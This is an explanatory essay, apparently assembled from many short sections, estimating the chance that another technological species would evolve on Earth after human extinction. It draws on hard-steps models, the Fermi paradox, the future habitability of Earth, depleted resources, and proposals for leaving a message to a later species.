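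Many animals learn from others, but they usually do not build on what they learn. *Beyond scaling* describes how crows can pass on knowledge of a dangerous person, across generations, to birds that have never encountered that person. The knowledge survives but does not improve. In a 2024 experiment at a sanctuary in Zambia, 66 chimpanzees had a puzzle box for three months and none of them worked out how to open it. After researchers trained two chimpanzees to open it, 14 others learned how. Chimpanzees can learn from others what they fail to invent themselves, which is a necessary part of accumulating knowledge. Humans repeat this process thousands of times, with each generation adding to what the last one knew.

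Mills and colleagues doubt that human intelligence is as unique as it looks. They point out that nearly every ability behind our technology exists in some form in other species. They also suggest that humanlike intelligence may have evolved more than once among our close relatives, and that our species then "pulled up the ladder" by driving the others to extinction. If so, our disappearance would give other animals a chance to evolve it. Neanderthals used fire and made complex tools, but they shared an ancestor with us well under a million years ago and probably inherited much of this ability from that ancestor, so they are weak evidence of a separate origin. Competition from humans also can't explain why humanlike intelligence didn't evolve in South America, which had no people until the last few tens of thousands of years.

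*Simon Conway Morris's new book* (2015), a post on the biology blog Why Evolution Is True, takes the opposite view, arguing that our mental abilities, including language, evolved only once, like the feather. On present evidence, that is right about full language. But the three traits in the table that arose only once may not have depended on separate strokes of luck. Language makes it much easier to pass on complicated skills, including how to make fire, so a species that evolved language might well acquire the other two.

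### What if human intelligence had an unusual cause?

Large brains use a lot of energy. Ours is about 2% of our weight but uses about 20% of our energy at rest, so it must have given our ancestors an advantage that outweighed this. If the advantage was in something ordinary, such as finding scattered food or living in complicated groups, many other species face the same pressures and some might also evolve large brains.

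On other theories, human intelligence was more of an accident. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in *The Mating Mind* (2000) that much of the human mind evolved through sexual selection, as the peacock's tail did. In his account, our ancestors preferred mates who were witty, musical or inventive, and the preference and the abilities increased together. Our intelligence would then have grown well beyond what survival required, because of a preference that could have been for some other trait, such as showy feathers.

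Nobody knows whether Miller is right, but even moderate confidence in theories of this kind limits how sure anyone can be that high intelligence would evolve again. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 70% chance that the cause was ordinary and a 30% chance that it was unusual. Suppose also that intelligence has an 80% chance of returning if the cause was ordinary, but only 5% if it was unusual. The overall chance is then about 58%. Even if an ordinary cause made a return certain, the overall chance would be only about 72%. Anyone who puts the chance above 99% must be almost sure that every such theory is wrong, or think that even an unusual cause would probably recur.

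Sexual selection acts on a huge number of species, so it might favour cleverness again over hundreds of millions of years. Male bowerbirds, for example, build and decorate elaborate structures to attract females. But far more birds attract mates with bright feathers or songs, and bowerbirds have not gone on to build anything else.

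## What can the timing of our own evolution tell us?

Comparisons with other animals are consistent with a wide range of answers, so some people look at dates instead. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees only a few million years ago, and complex animals can probably live on Earth for hundreds of millions of years more. If evolution produced a technological species that quickly once, it seems to have plenty of time to do so again.

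The simplest way to turn this into a probability is to assume that a later species has the same small chance of appearing in every year, however much time has already passed. The wait then follows an exponential distribution. If the average wait is *τ* and the habitable window is *T*, the chance that no such species evolves in that window is e^(−*T*/*τ*), where e is about 2.718. That chance is 37% if the window is as long as the average wait, and about 0.005% if it is ten times as long.

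A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum applied this formula to two cases, taking *T* as 1 billion years. In one, chimpanzees survive and the average wait is 5.5 million years, roughly the time since their lineage split from ours. The chance of no re-evolution is then about 10⁻⁷⁹, similar to the chance of picking one particular atom at random from the observable universe. The contributor accepted that the true chance was higher, because the model might be wrong.

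The other case is a repeat of the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. The contributor reasoned that another such disaster had an even chance of striking before a new intelligent species evolved, and so doubled that figure to get an average wait of 132 million years. This gives a 0.05% chance that intelligent life would not evolve again.

The answer for the asteroid depends heavily on how long Earth stays habitable. In the online *End Notes* to his 2022 book *What We Owe The Future*, William MacAskill settled on a cautious 500 million years. Halving the window from a billion years to 500 million raises the chance of failure from 0.05% to about 2.3%.

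### How much can one wait tell us?

Each figure for *τ* comes from a single stretch of history, so neither is an average. Someone who has caught a bus once, after waiting five minutes, has learned something about how often the buses run. But she shouldn't assume that the average wait is exactly five minutes and conclude that she will almost never wait an hour.

To allow for this uncertainty, suppose that before looking at any dates, we think the average wait *τ* is as likely to be between 1 and 10 million years as between 10 and 100 million, and so on for every other power of ten. We then observe one wait of length *t*. Averaging e^(−*T*/*τ*) over the values of *τ* that remain plausible gives a chance of *t*/(*t* + *T*) that the next wait is longer than *T*. If *T* equals *t*, this is 50%, as it should be, since either of two waits from the same process is equally likely to be the longer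 one.

| Wait used | Habitable window | Chance of no re-evolution if the wait is the exact average | Chance if it is a single observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 million years | 1 billion years | 10⁻⁷⁹ | 0.5% |
| 5.5 million years | 500 million years | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1% |
| 132 million years | 1 billion years | 0.05% | 12% |
| 132 million years | 500 million years | 2.3% | 21% |

So most of the apparent certainty came from treating one gap as an average. Re-evolution still looks likely on these figures, especially if chimpanzees survive. But the figures also depend on our own history being a fair sample of how long evolution takes, and there is a good reason to doubt that.

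### Why our own history is a biased sample

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that humans appeared when Earth was nearly 5 billion years old, about half the roughly 10 billion years that the Sun will burn steadily. This coincidence is puzzling because biological evolution and the burning of hydrogen in stars seem unrelated, so one might have taken thousands of times longer than the other.

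Carter reasoned that if intelligence usually evolved in much less time than a star lasts, we should expect to find ourselves on a young planet. It would be a strange coincidence if the two times were usually about the same. He therefore preferred the view that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts. Most planets would then never produce it, and the few that did would have to do so before their star made them uninhabitable. Observers could find themselves only on those few planets, which is an observation selection effect.

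Carter explained the long wait by supposing that intelligence depends on one or more hard steps, transitions that were unlikely to happen in the time available. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) compares them to throwing two sixes in a row with a die. A player with hundreds of throws will almost certainly manage it, but one with only a dozen probably won't.

The mathematics is short. Suppose that *n* steps must happen in a fixed order, and that they have rates λ₁, λ₂, … λₙ per year, all very low. Pick any set of dates in the right order. The chance that the steps happen in those particular years is about λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ, because at such low rates it is almost certain that nothing happens in the years between. Every other set of dates in the right order has the same chance. There are about *T*ⁿ ways to choose *n* dates from a window of *T* years, and only one in *n*!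 of them has the right order (*n*! means 1 × 2 × … × *n*). The chance of completing every step is therefore about:

(λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ) × *T*ⁿ / *n*!

To find how the dates are distributed among the planets that succeed, we divide the chance of each set of dates by this total. The rates appear in both and cancel out, so the dates are spread like *n* points chosen at random within the window. They divide it into *n* + 1 parts of equal average length, and the last part is the time left after intelligence has evolved.

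For example, suppose a planet stays habitable for 5 billion years and needs two steps, one with an average wait of 50 billion years and the other with an average wait of 5,000 billion. Only about one such planet in 20,000 completes both. On the planets that do, the steps happen after about 1.7 and 3.3 billion years on average. The inhabitants could not tell from these dates that one step was a hundred times harder than the other, or that either was hard.

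The dates give some information about how many hard steps there were. Carter first thought that Earth would stay habitable for about another 5 billion years, which suggested only one or two steps. Later climate research cut this to about 1 billion years, roughly a sixth of the total habitable period, which fits five or six steps better. Other researchers have estimated four, or any number up to twelve.

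### Which steps would evolution have to repeat?

Proposed hard steps often include the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with nuclei, animals with many cells, and humans. After a catastrophe that killed humans but spared rats and crows, evolution would have to repeat only the last step. The others could all have been extremely unlikely without affecting the chance of re-evolution, because every surviving animal would inherit the results.

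The chance of intelligent life evolving again depends on whether a hard step lies between the survivors and a technological civilisation. If there is one, and it takes 10 billion years on average, it would have only about a 5% chance of happening within 500 million years and about a 10% chance within 1 billion years. A planet where that step had already happened once could have a history just like ours.

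The timing is evidence against a long series of hard steps in the recent past. Our lineage split from that of birds and lizards 320 million years ago. If Earth has another 500 million years, evolution will have had 820 million years since the split, and it produced us 39% of the way through. On a planet where intelligent life evolves within that window, the chance of it evolving this early would be 39% if one hard step remained at the split, 15% with two, 6% with three and less than 1% with five. So there may well have been one hard step since then, or perhaps two, but probably not five.

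Other animals provide better evidence, because the selection effect does not apply to them. Our own ancestors had to become intelligent for us to ask the question, but crows and octopuses did not. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom made this argument in 2012 while considering whether the evolution of human intelligence shows that engineers could build something similar. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), they counted octopuses, crows and elephants as unbiased evidence and concluded that selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument".

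That evidence does not extend to full language or to knowledge that builds up over generations. If there is a hard step between crow-level intelligence and civilisation, it is probably the development of these two things.

### Was the last step quick?

An obvious reply is that the last step cannot have been hard, because our ancestors went from something like a chimpanzee to building radio telescopes in only 6 or 7 million years, with hundreds of millions of years to spare.

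The hard-step model makes this reply testable. If just one hard step remained, its date should be equally likely to fall anywhere in the time left. With 500 million years left, the chance of it falling in the first 6.5 million would be about 1.3%. If the step were easy, with an average wait of 6.5 million years, the chance of it happening that soon would be 63%. The short gap therefore seems to favour an easy step by a factor of nearly 50.

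We chose chimpanzees as the starting point because they are our closest living relatives, but lineages split so often that almost every species has a fairly recent relative. If elephants had built the first civilisation, their scientists would have noticed how recently African and Asian elephants separated, and they might have concluded that the step from ordinary elephants to intelligent ones was easy. The split from chimpanzees shows how quickly intelligence like ours can evolve in a lineage that succeeds, but we can learn very little from it about how many lineages fail.

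The result changes when we start from other points:

- Primates appeared roughly 60 million years ago. Starting there, and again assuming 500 million years to come, humans evolved in the first 11% of the time available. That is mild evidence for an easy step.
- Vertebrates were living on land by about 340 million years ago. Starting there, humans evolved 40% of the way through, which is unremarkable for a hard step.

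Both choices involve hindsight. We pick out primates because we are primates. The land vertebrates are a fairer starting point, since they include most of the animals that might replace us, but much had to change between the earliest of them and an ape. Those 340 million years could have been taken up by a long series of easy steps just as well as by a single hard step.

### What happens when the rates are unknown?

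*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) turns Carter's argument into a statistical model. Carter assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were. The paper instead starts with specific steps (the origin of life, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction and intelligence) and estimates how long each would take on average.

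They started by assuming almost nothing about how long each step takes, treating every power of ten between the time a bacterium takes to divide and 10 billion billion years as equally likely. Then they updated these probabilities using the dates in the fossil record. To correct for the selection effect, they divided the likelihood of the observed dates by the chance that all the steps would happen before Earth became uninhabitable.

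With this correction, the dates rule out average waits much shorter than the ones we observe, but not much longer ones. This is because the likelihood never falls to zero, however rare the steps are. In the version with two steps, over 90% of the final probability went to rates that gave Earth less than a 1% chance of producing intelligence. With three or four steps, about 99% did.

These percentages are not estimates of the chance of re-evolution, because they cover the whole path from a lifeless planet. A rough calculation applies the same method to the final step alone. Start the clock with land vertebrates 340 million years ago, assume that 500 million years remain, and let the average wait be anything up to some maximum:

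| Longest average wait allowed | Chance that intelligence evolves again |
|---|---|
| 10 billion years | about 43% |
| 1,000 billion years | about 22% |
| 10 billion billion years, as in Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | about 8% |

Every row uses the same dates, so the answers differ only because the starting assumptions differ. Anyone who assumes the last step might have been astronomically unlikely will get a low answer, and the fossil record can't rule out that assumption. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) makes the same point about the origin of life, whose timing may be "a selection effect, not a rate measurement".

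Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think there is reason to take such enormous waits seriously for intelligence. If a transition needs a particular combination of *N* changes, each of which could go one of two ways, the rate of reaching it falls as 2⁻ᴺ. Thirty such changes would make the transition about a billion times slower. They suggest that language might have needed a combination of this kind, if its parts were useless until they came together. Other researchers think language evolved gradually, as the eye did, with every improvement useful in itself. In that case natural selection could have kept each change as it came, and waits of a billion billion years would be far too long. The evidence from other animals also favours gradual evolution for much of the path to intelligence, so the 8% looks too pessimistic, though it's harder to say by how much.

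Researchers also disagree about whether to correct for the selection effect at all. Under the self-indication assumption, we should favour theories on which more observers exist, because those theories make our own existence more likely. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that this would reverse their result and make fast rates likely. For the final step alone, it cancels the correction and leaves the simple formula for a single wait, which puts the chance of re-evolution at about 60%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues object that the assumption also strongly favours any bizarre theory with enough observers, such as one in which every planet has a vast number of copies on other planes of existence.

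Daniel Whitmire challenges the correction on different grounds. According to *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026), he argues that Earth before life was a typical planet of its kind, so what happened next is informative, although it is only one data point. He is discussing the origin of life, but the same reasoning would apply to intelligence. The argument would be convincing if somebody had picked Earth before life began and waited to see what happened. But we picked it afterwards, because we live here, so Carter's objection still seems right unless one accepts something like the self-indication assumption.

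### Did evolution have to wait for the planet?

Carter had written that it was difficult to think of any reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed. In 2025, Mills and colleagues published the most thorough challenge to the hard-steps model, arguing that there are many geological reasons for a delay and that oxygen is the clearest.

Earth's atmosphere had almost no oxygen until about 2.2 to 2.4 billion years ago, and oxygen settled near its present level only about 400 to 420 million years ago. Judging from the highest places where people live permanently, humans need at least 53 to 59% of today's level. An open fire needs about 88%. So for roughly nine-tenths of Earth's history, no species could have lived as we do or smelted metal, however intelligent it was. On this view, humans appeared late because the planet became suitable late, and each major step may have been likely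 once conditions allowed it.

Mills and colleagues also explain why some older steps seem to have happened only once. The first lineage to take a step may have shut out later ones, as they suggest humans did, or other lineages may have taken the same step and died out without leaving a trace. Plant chloroplasts, for example, descend from bacteria that moved into another cell more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated this as a unique event. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* separately acquired photosynthetic bacteria about 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would have recognised them as a second case.

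This makes the older steps seem less unlikely, but a later species would inherit those steps anyway. The period that matters for re-evolution is the roughly 400 million years between when there was first enough oxygen and the first human civilisation. Low oxygen explains why no animal lit a fire 600 million years ago, but not why none did 200 million years ago. Carter considered an earlier version of the objection in 2007 and calculated that if the window opened only when oxygen rose, the timing would suggest one or two hard steps instead of five or six, and that one would be enough to make re-evolution unlikely. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested a version in which intelligence was impossible until vertebrates lived on land. Fast rates became more likely, but very slow ones remained possible.

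Mills and colleagues propose testing for hard steps by looking at the atmospheres of planets around other stars, and do not claim to have disproved them already. If none of the steps is hard, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. We would learn a good deal about photosynthesis from such a finding, but only signs of technology could show that the step to a civilisation was also easy.

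The economist Robin Hanson, who helped develop the hard-steps model, replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?*. He granted that any single step might have been waiting for the right conditions. But the major steps are spread roughly evenly through Earth's history, and the gaps between them are about as long as the time that remains. Hard steps predict this pattern, which he thought would be a remarkable coincidence without them. He also complained that Mills and colleagues had not explained why the universe looks empty. If every step up to a civilisation like ours is easy, something later must stop nearly all such civilisations from spreading through space.

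The even spacing is weaker evidence than it seems, because the choice of steps is partly subjective, and people who expect even spacing may choose steps that show it. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) continues the debate, treating the criticism by Mills and colleagues as having weakened Hanson's related model of expanding alien civilisations.

Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, defend the idea of hard steps but propose a different list. They argue that two thresholds matter most, the origin of the genetic code and the origin of symbolic language. In both cases, a code is useless without something to interpret it, and the interpreter depends on the code. Genes, for example, carry the instructions for building the machinery that reads them. The code and its interpreter must therefore develop together, along with some feedback that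 keeps them matched. The researchers use game theory to argue that only a narrow range of evolutionary paths achieves this.

This proposal counts against re-evolution. Rats and crows already have the genetic code, but their descendants would still have to evolve language. Even if the path to language is narrow, some species might still take it when thousands of them are evolving for hundreds of millions of years. Nobody knows how to estimate from the path's narrowness how long that would take.

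### Does the empty sky count against re-evolution?

The empty universe that Hanson complained about is another kind of evidence. Our galaxy has more than 100 billion stars, and many are much older than the Sun. If technological species evolved easily, we might expect to see signs of some of them, but we have seen none. In 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where they all were, and the puzzle became known as the Fermi paradox.

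MacAskill treats this silence as a reason to doubt that another species would replace us. It suggests that at least one step between a lifeless planet and a spacefaring civilisation is extremely unlikely. Nobody knows which step that is, so it could be the one from ordinary animals to a technological species. If so, we were lucky, and we shouldn't expect another such species to evolve after us.

The strength of this argument depends on where the unlikely step lies. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the silence should not have surprised anyone. The usual method multiplies best guesses for the number of suitable planets, the chance of life on each, the chance of intelligence and so on. The result often implies a crowded galaxy, but only because the method leaves out how uncertain the guesses are.

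They illustrate this with an imaginary case in which nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2, are multiplied to give the chance that a star has a civilisation. If every factor is 0.1, the middle of the range, a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilisations and would almost certainly not be empty. But if each factor is equally likely to take any value in the range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because a few low factors are enough to make the product tiny.

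Using its own estimates of what scientists know, "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" found a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, before accounting for the fact that we have detected no other civilizations. Accounting for it raises the chances to between 53% and 99.6% for the galaxy and between 39% and 85% for the observable universe, depending on which observations one counts.

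In their model, the main reason we see no alien civilizations is that life rarely begins, because the origin of life is where they were most uncertain. They allowed its rate to vary over hundreds of powers of ten. For the chance that intelligence evolves on a planet with life, they used a range from 0.1% to 100%, taken from earlier published guesses. Evidence that something is rare mainly affects estimates of the factors we know least about, so the absence of visible aliens drastically lowered their estimates for the origin of life and had much less effect on the other factors. If they are right, that absence is only weak evidence against re-evolution, which would start on a planet full of animals.

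That conclusion partly reflects the ranges they chose. A wider range for intelligence would have made intelligence a larger part of the explanation. Sandberg and Drexler also co-wrote the 2021 study by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, which allowed for enormous waits for intelligence too and produced much more pessimistic results. Both choices are defensible, and the data do not show which is better.

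A crude way to quantify MacAskill's doubt is to suppose that exactly one of the five popular candidates was extraordinarily unlikely, and that each is equally likely to be the one. The chance that it was the last step is then 20%. The figure would be higher if several of the steps were hard. The crows, apes and octopuses lower it, because they show that much of the path to intelligence was not hard. A doubt of roughly this size seems reasonable, and it is large enough to make the 10⁻⁷⁹ irrelevant.

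### What probabilities have people given?

Few people have published a figure for re-evolution, and those who have were not all answering the same question.

| Who | What survives | Chance that intelligence evolves again |
|---|---|---|
| Forum contributor using the exponential formula | What survived the dinosaurs' extinction | 99.95% |
| Another forum contributor | Not specified | About 80%, later revised upwards |
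| Christiano | Lizards and smaller animals | More likely than not |
| Harling, for illustration only | Everything except humans | 30% |
| Harling, for illustration only | No land vertebrates above 25 kilograms | 5% |
| Ord | Not specified | Much smaller than people imagine |

In reply to the exponential formula, the contributor who gave about 80% objected that some unknown filter might make intelligence unlikely to return, but later became more optimistic because the gap between primates and civilisation was so short. That justifies only a small revision to the figure, since we chose primates as the starting point in hindsight.

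Christiano's guess about lizards is close to what a formula gives, though he did not base it on one. If we treat the 320 million years since our lineages split as a single observed wait, and assume 500 million years remain, the chance of success is 61%. Correcting for the selection effect would lower this figure, and it would be higher if Earth stays habitable for a billion years. Both his guess and a guess of 30% are therefore reasonable.

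The 99.95% figure is much harder to defend. It requires near certainty that no hard step lies between small mammals and a civilisation, which the dates of our evolution do not justify. A figure below 1% would instead require confidence that the last step was so hard that its average wait was more than 50 billion years. If chimpanzees survived as well, the chance should be somewhat higher than for lizards, but perhaps not by much, because the hard part may have been language, which chimpanzees have not evolved either.

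## What time, materials and knowledge would a later species have?

The chance that intelligence evolves again depends partly on how long Earth stays fit for complex life. With 500 million years left, the chance that the descendants of lizards would produce a technological species was 61% under the formula for a single wait. It would be 44% with 250 million years and 76% with a billion. Scientists have defended all three time spans and some longer ones. Their estimates differ mostly because they are dating the end of different things.

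### How long does complex life have?

The Sun brightens as it ages because fusing hydrogen makes its core denser, and a denser core fuses hydrogen faster. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) uses a standard formula for this brightening, which gives Earth about 4% more sunlight than today in 500 million years, 9% more in a billion and 20% more in 2 billion.

Weathering, the reaction of rocks with carbon dioxide dissolved in rain, offsets some of the warming. Rivers carry the products to the sea, where shells and sediments trap the carbon on the sea floor until volcanoes return it to the air. Weathering speeds up in a warmer climate, so a brighter Sun leaves less carbon dioxide in the air, which weakens the greenhouse effect. But plants starve if weathering removes too much carbon dioxide and overheat if it removes too little, and in both cases the animals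 that eat them die too.

In 1982, James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield estimated that plants would survive for another 100 million years. They assumed that photosynthesis would fail once carbon dioxide fell below 150 parts per million, compared with a little over 400 today. That limit is roughly right for C3 plants, which include nearly all trees. In 1992, Ken Caldeira and James Kasting noted that C4 plants, such as maize and sugar cane, concentrate carbon dioxide inside their leaves and can survive at 10 parts per million. Their estimate was 900 million years, and most later studies gave between 500 million and 1.3 billion.

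Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, raised the estimate again, to between 1.6 and 1.86 billion years. Recent data suggest that weathering depends less on temperature than earlier models assumed, so carbon dioxide would fall more slowly and heat would eventually kill the plants. They also assumed that plants can survive up to 65°C instead of the usual 50°C. Their evidence is a grass that stays healthy for weeks in soil heated to 65°C for ten hours a day, with help from a fungus that carries a virus. That limit is generous for a whole planet's vegetation, and using 50°C would shorten the estimate by up to a few hundred million years.

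Two later studies mostly support the longer window. In *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan*, Zhu, Graham and Abbot (2025) added weathering on the sea floor, which cut the estimate by about 300 million years if the weathering depended strongly on temperature. When they also let volcanic activity vary randomly by as much as it has over the past billion years, plants died out early in a sizeable share of those simulations, so the longer window is less secure than the paper's title implies. Haqq-Misra and Wolf used a three-dimensional climate model and got 1.35 to 1.87 billion years. However, in a different three-dimensional model, published in 2013, Earth started to lose its oceans after only about 1.1 billion years.

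Animals also need oxygen. Ozaki and Reinhard (2021), in *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere*, simulated the last 600 million years of Earth's chemistry about 400,000 times, kept the 4,787 runs that ended with conditions like today's, and continued those into the future. On average, oxygen stayed above a tenth of its present level for 1.05 billion years and above a hundredth for 1.08 billion, so the final collapse is very fast. In the model, heat and a shortage of carbon dioxide for plants are the main causes. If Graham and colleagues are right about weathering, oxygen might last longer. But a technological species would struggle well before oxygen fell to a tenth of its present level, because it could no longer light an open fire.

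Large animals would probably die out before the last plants. *Swansong Biospheres* (2012) explains that large mammals and birds need more oxygen than smaller animals, that heat harms mammal embryos, and that big plant-eaters would run short of food. Birds might outlast mammals of the same size because they can fly to cooler places. *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020) also predicts that large mammals and birds would die out first, but it treats the evolution of intelligence as possible until plants die, which it estimates will happen in 900 million years.

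Continental drift may affect mammals sooner than any of this. In about 250 million years, the continents are likely to merge into a single supercontinent, Pangea Ultima. *Climate extremes likely to drive land mammal extinction during next supercontinent assembly* (Farnsworth, Lo and Valdes, 2023) models its climate with a slightly brighter Sun and 410 to 816 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Much of the land would be in the tropics and far from the sea. Temperatures of 40 to 50°C would be widespread, and only 8 to 16% of the land would be habitable for mammals, according to the University of Bristol's *New research reveals extreme heat likely to wipe out humans and mammals*. The researchers call these predictions uncertain and think mammals may already be extinct by then, according to Scimex's *If climate change doesn't get us, the supercontinent will*.

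| What happens | Years from now | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Most land becomes too hot for mammals | 250 million | Farnsworth and colleagues |
| C3 plants, including nearly all trees, die out | 500 to 800 million | Graham and colleagues |
| Oxygen falls below a tenth of today's level | 1.05 billion | Ozaki and Reinhard |
| The last land plants die | 1.35 to 1.87 billion | Haqq-Misra and Wolf |

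The supercontinent would not necessarily rule out intelligent life. If the total area of land stays about the same, 8% of it is still about one and a half times the area of Australia. Many reptiles and birds cope with heat better than mammals do, and the ancestors of all three groups lived on the last supercontinent, Pangaea. Losing the forests might be worse, because most monkeys live in them and wood is the obvious fuel for a first fire. MacAskill's cautious figure of 500 million years therefore still looks reasonable for land animals in general, although some plants may last three times that long and 250 million years is a safer figure for large mammals.

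The longer estimates for plants also lower the number of hard steps that Carter's model suggests. Graham and colleagues calculate two or three instead of four or five.

### What would we have left in the ground?

A species that evolved hands and language would still need materials. The forum contributor who put the chance of failure at 0.05% did not treat this need as an obstacle. He used "full recovery" to mean reaching our present state with about the same prospects as we have.

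One writer, who made a set of online calculators to estimate the effects of repeated collapses of civilisation, disagreed, arguing that most of what we had used up would still be missing after tens of millions of years. Fossil fuels accumulated over the whole history of complex life so far, and complex life has only about as long left, so at best the same amount could form again. Uranium that can sustain a nuclear reaction would never return, and phosphate scattered thinly across the sea floor would never again be worth mining. A later species might therefore be unable to leave the planet's surface.

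| Material | Does geology renew it? | Would a second industrial revolution need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Coal and oil | Yes, over tens of millions of years | Probably not, but it would be much harder without coal |
| Copper ore | Yes, over millions to tens of millions of years | Yes, for electricity |
| Iron ore | The largest deposits no, small ones within centuries | Yes, but iron is very common |
| Phosphate rock | Yes, over millions to tens of millions of years | Not at first, but a large population would |
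| Fissile uranium | No, it decays | No |

The outlook for fossil fuels is less bleak than the one presented with the calculators, especially if the later species takes 100 million years to appear. Coal forms when dead plants pile up in swamps faster than they rot, and sediment then buries and heats them. The most famous deposits are about 300 million years old, but the coal in the giant mines of Wyoming's Powder River Basin formed less than 66 million years ago. Oil forms from plankton in sea-floor mud on a similar timescale.

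A species descended from chimpanzees might appear within a few million years. That is too soon for much new coal to form, so the species would depend on the coal we left. If we died out this century, most of the world's coal would still be there, though less of it would be easy to reach.

Britain could hardly have industrialised as it did without coal. The historian Tony Wrigley estimated that replacing the coal burned in England and Wales in 1850 would have taken a forest one and a half times their size. But charcoal can smelt iron, as it still does in Brazil, and rivers can drive mills and generators. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a guide to rebuilding civilisation, thought an industrial revolution without coal would be at least very difficult. MacAskill was more hopeful about human survivors of a collapse, giving them roughly a 95% chance of recovering with coal and 90% without. Unlike those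 survivors, a new species would have to discover that engines and electricity were possible.

Using metals does not destroy them. Corroded copper turns into minerals much like those in some copper ores, and copper is mainly lost when water spreads it too thinly to mine. Hot fluids from magma then concentrate it again beneath chains of volcanoes. The ore at El Teniente in Chile, one of the world's largest copper mines, is only about 5 million years old. The largest iron deposits formed more than 1.8 billion years ago, when the sea contained little oxygen and a lot of dissolved iron, so similar deposits will not form while the air is breathable. But iron makes up about 5% of Earth's crust, and the bog iron that Viking smiths used can build up within centuries.

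The argument about phosphate seems wrong over long periods, because most phosphate rock forms on the sea floor. Plankton take up phosphorus that currents bring from deep water, their remains collect in the sediment, and the sediment later rises above sea level. Morocco's enormous deposits formed this way, mostly between about 70 and 45 million years ago. Until it found such deposits, a later species could fertilise its fields with manure, bones and bird droppings.

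Of uranium's natural isotopes, only uranium-235 readily sustains a chain reaction, and half of it decays every 704 million years. It makes up 0.72% of natural uranium now but would make up about 0.48% in 500 million years. A simple graphite reactor like the one Fermi built in 1942, which ran on natural uranium, would then no longer work. A later species would have to enrich its uranium first, and its first nuclear bomb would also be harder to build.

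None of this would necessarily stop a later species from reaching space. Rockets can burn hydrogen and oxygen, which anyone with enough electricity can make from water. The argument about cost is more convincing. If copper and other materials were scarce, a country might have to save for years to pay for the insulated wiring in one spacecraft. Such shortages would be more likely to slow a civilisation than to stop it.

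### Would it survive its own inventions?

The contributor replied that these were good points but had little force, because a permanent failure would require two extremely unlikely catastrophes in a row. He put the yearly chance of human extinction at about 6 in a trillion from nuclear war and about 2 in 100 trillion from asteroids and comets.

This reply does not help to estimate what would happen after human extinction, because the first catastrophe would already have occurred, however unlikely it was. That extinction would also be strong evidence that such catastrophes are more common than his figures imply. Poor resources would affect the later species throughout its history, so they should not be counted as a second rare event. His figures also leave out advanced AI, which a later species would presumably learn to build.

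A later species that reaches our level of technology has therefore not yet recovered what was lost, because it may still destroy itself with that technology, as we may. Let *q* be the probability that such a species survives its own wars, engineered diseases and AI and goes on to a long and secure future. If a human future of that kind is worth 1, the expected value that remains after a pandemic is *pqr*, not *pr*.

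The value of *q* depends heavily on how long the dangerous period lasts. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. A species that faced the same risk every century would have an 83% chance of surviving one century, 40% of surviving five and 16% of surviving ten. Scarce resources could therefore matter even if they only slowed progress. Engineering a disease takes far less metal and energy than settling another planet, so a poor civilisation might gain the means to destroy itself thousands of years before it could spread beyond Earth. But slower progress would also give it more time to take precautions, which might lower the risk in each century.

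If humans destroyed themselves, that would lower the estimate of *q*. If we start with no idea what *q* is and treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the average is 50%. If the only technological species we know of then destroys itself, the average falls to 33%. This assumes that the later species would face much the same dangers as we did, but it might be more cautious or more peaceful.

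A low *q* does not always weaken the case for treating AI takeover as worse, because the fraction of the loss that a later species would make up depends on its chances of a secure future relative to ours. If humans had only a 50% chance of a secure future, the pandemic destroyed only half of such a future in expectation. A later species with the same 50% chance would make up *pr* of that loss, the same fraction as if both species were certain to survive.

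If the later species also died out, a third might evolve, but this adds little to the overall chance of success. Suppose that *p* and *q* are both 50% and that half of the species that fail leave suitable animals behind. The chance that the first later species succeeds is 25%, and allowing unlimited further attempts raises the overall chance only to about 29%. This is an overestimate, because each attempt would use up part of the habitable window.

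### Could we leave it a message?

We might improve a later species' chances by telling it what went wrong. Christiano suggested explaining which technologies seem good on balance and how to set up institutions that make self-destruction less likely. He would especially want to warn it about AI alignment, which it might not have thought about yet. Wiblin imagined sending people in the past the game theory of nuclear deterrence but not the instructions for building the bomb. We would have to choose carefully what to send, since knowledge that speeds up technology could also make its dangers arrive sooner.

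Christiano thought getting anyone to find the message was the hardest part. He told Wiblin and Harris that he had expected this to be easy, then discovered that almost nothing works. Over hundreds of millions of years, a monument would wear away or end up deep underground. The leading suggestion, from Jan Kulveit, was to use a very large magnetic anomaly in Russia. A magnetic anomaly is a place where the rocks distort Earth's magnetic field, so a civilisation with compasses might notice it early. Tectonic movement is also unlikely to disturb this one. The senders could alter the anomaly or bury messages at obvious points within it. They could also make thousands of other sites, each with a map of all the rest, so finding one would be enough.

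Storing the information is easier, because a small object can last much longer than a landmark. Christiano thought etching it into a hard material would probably be enough.

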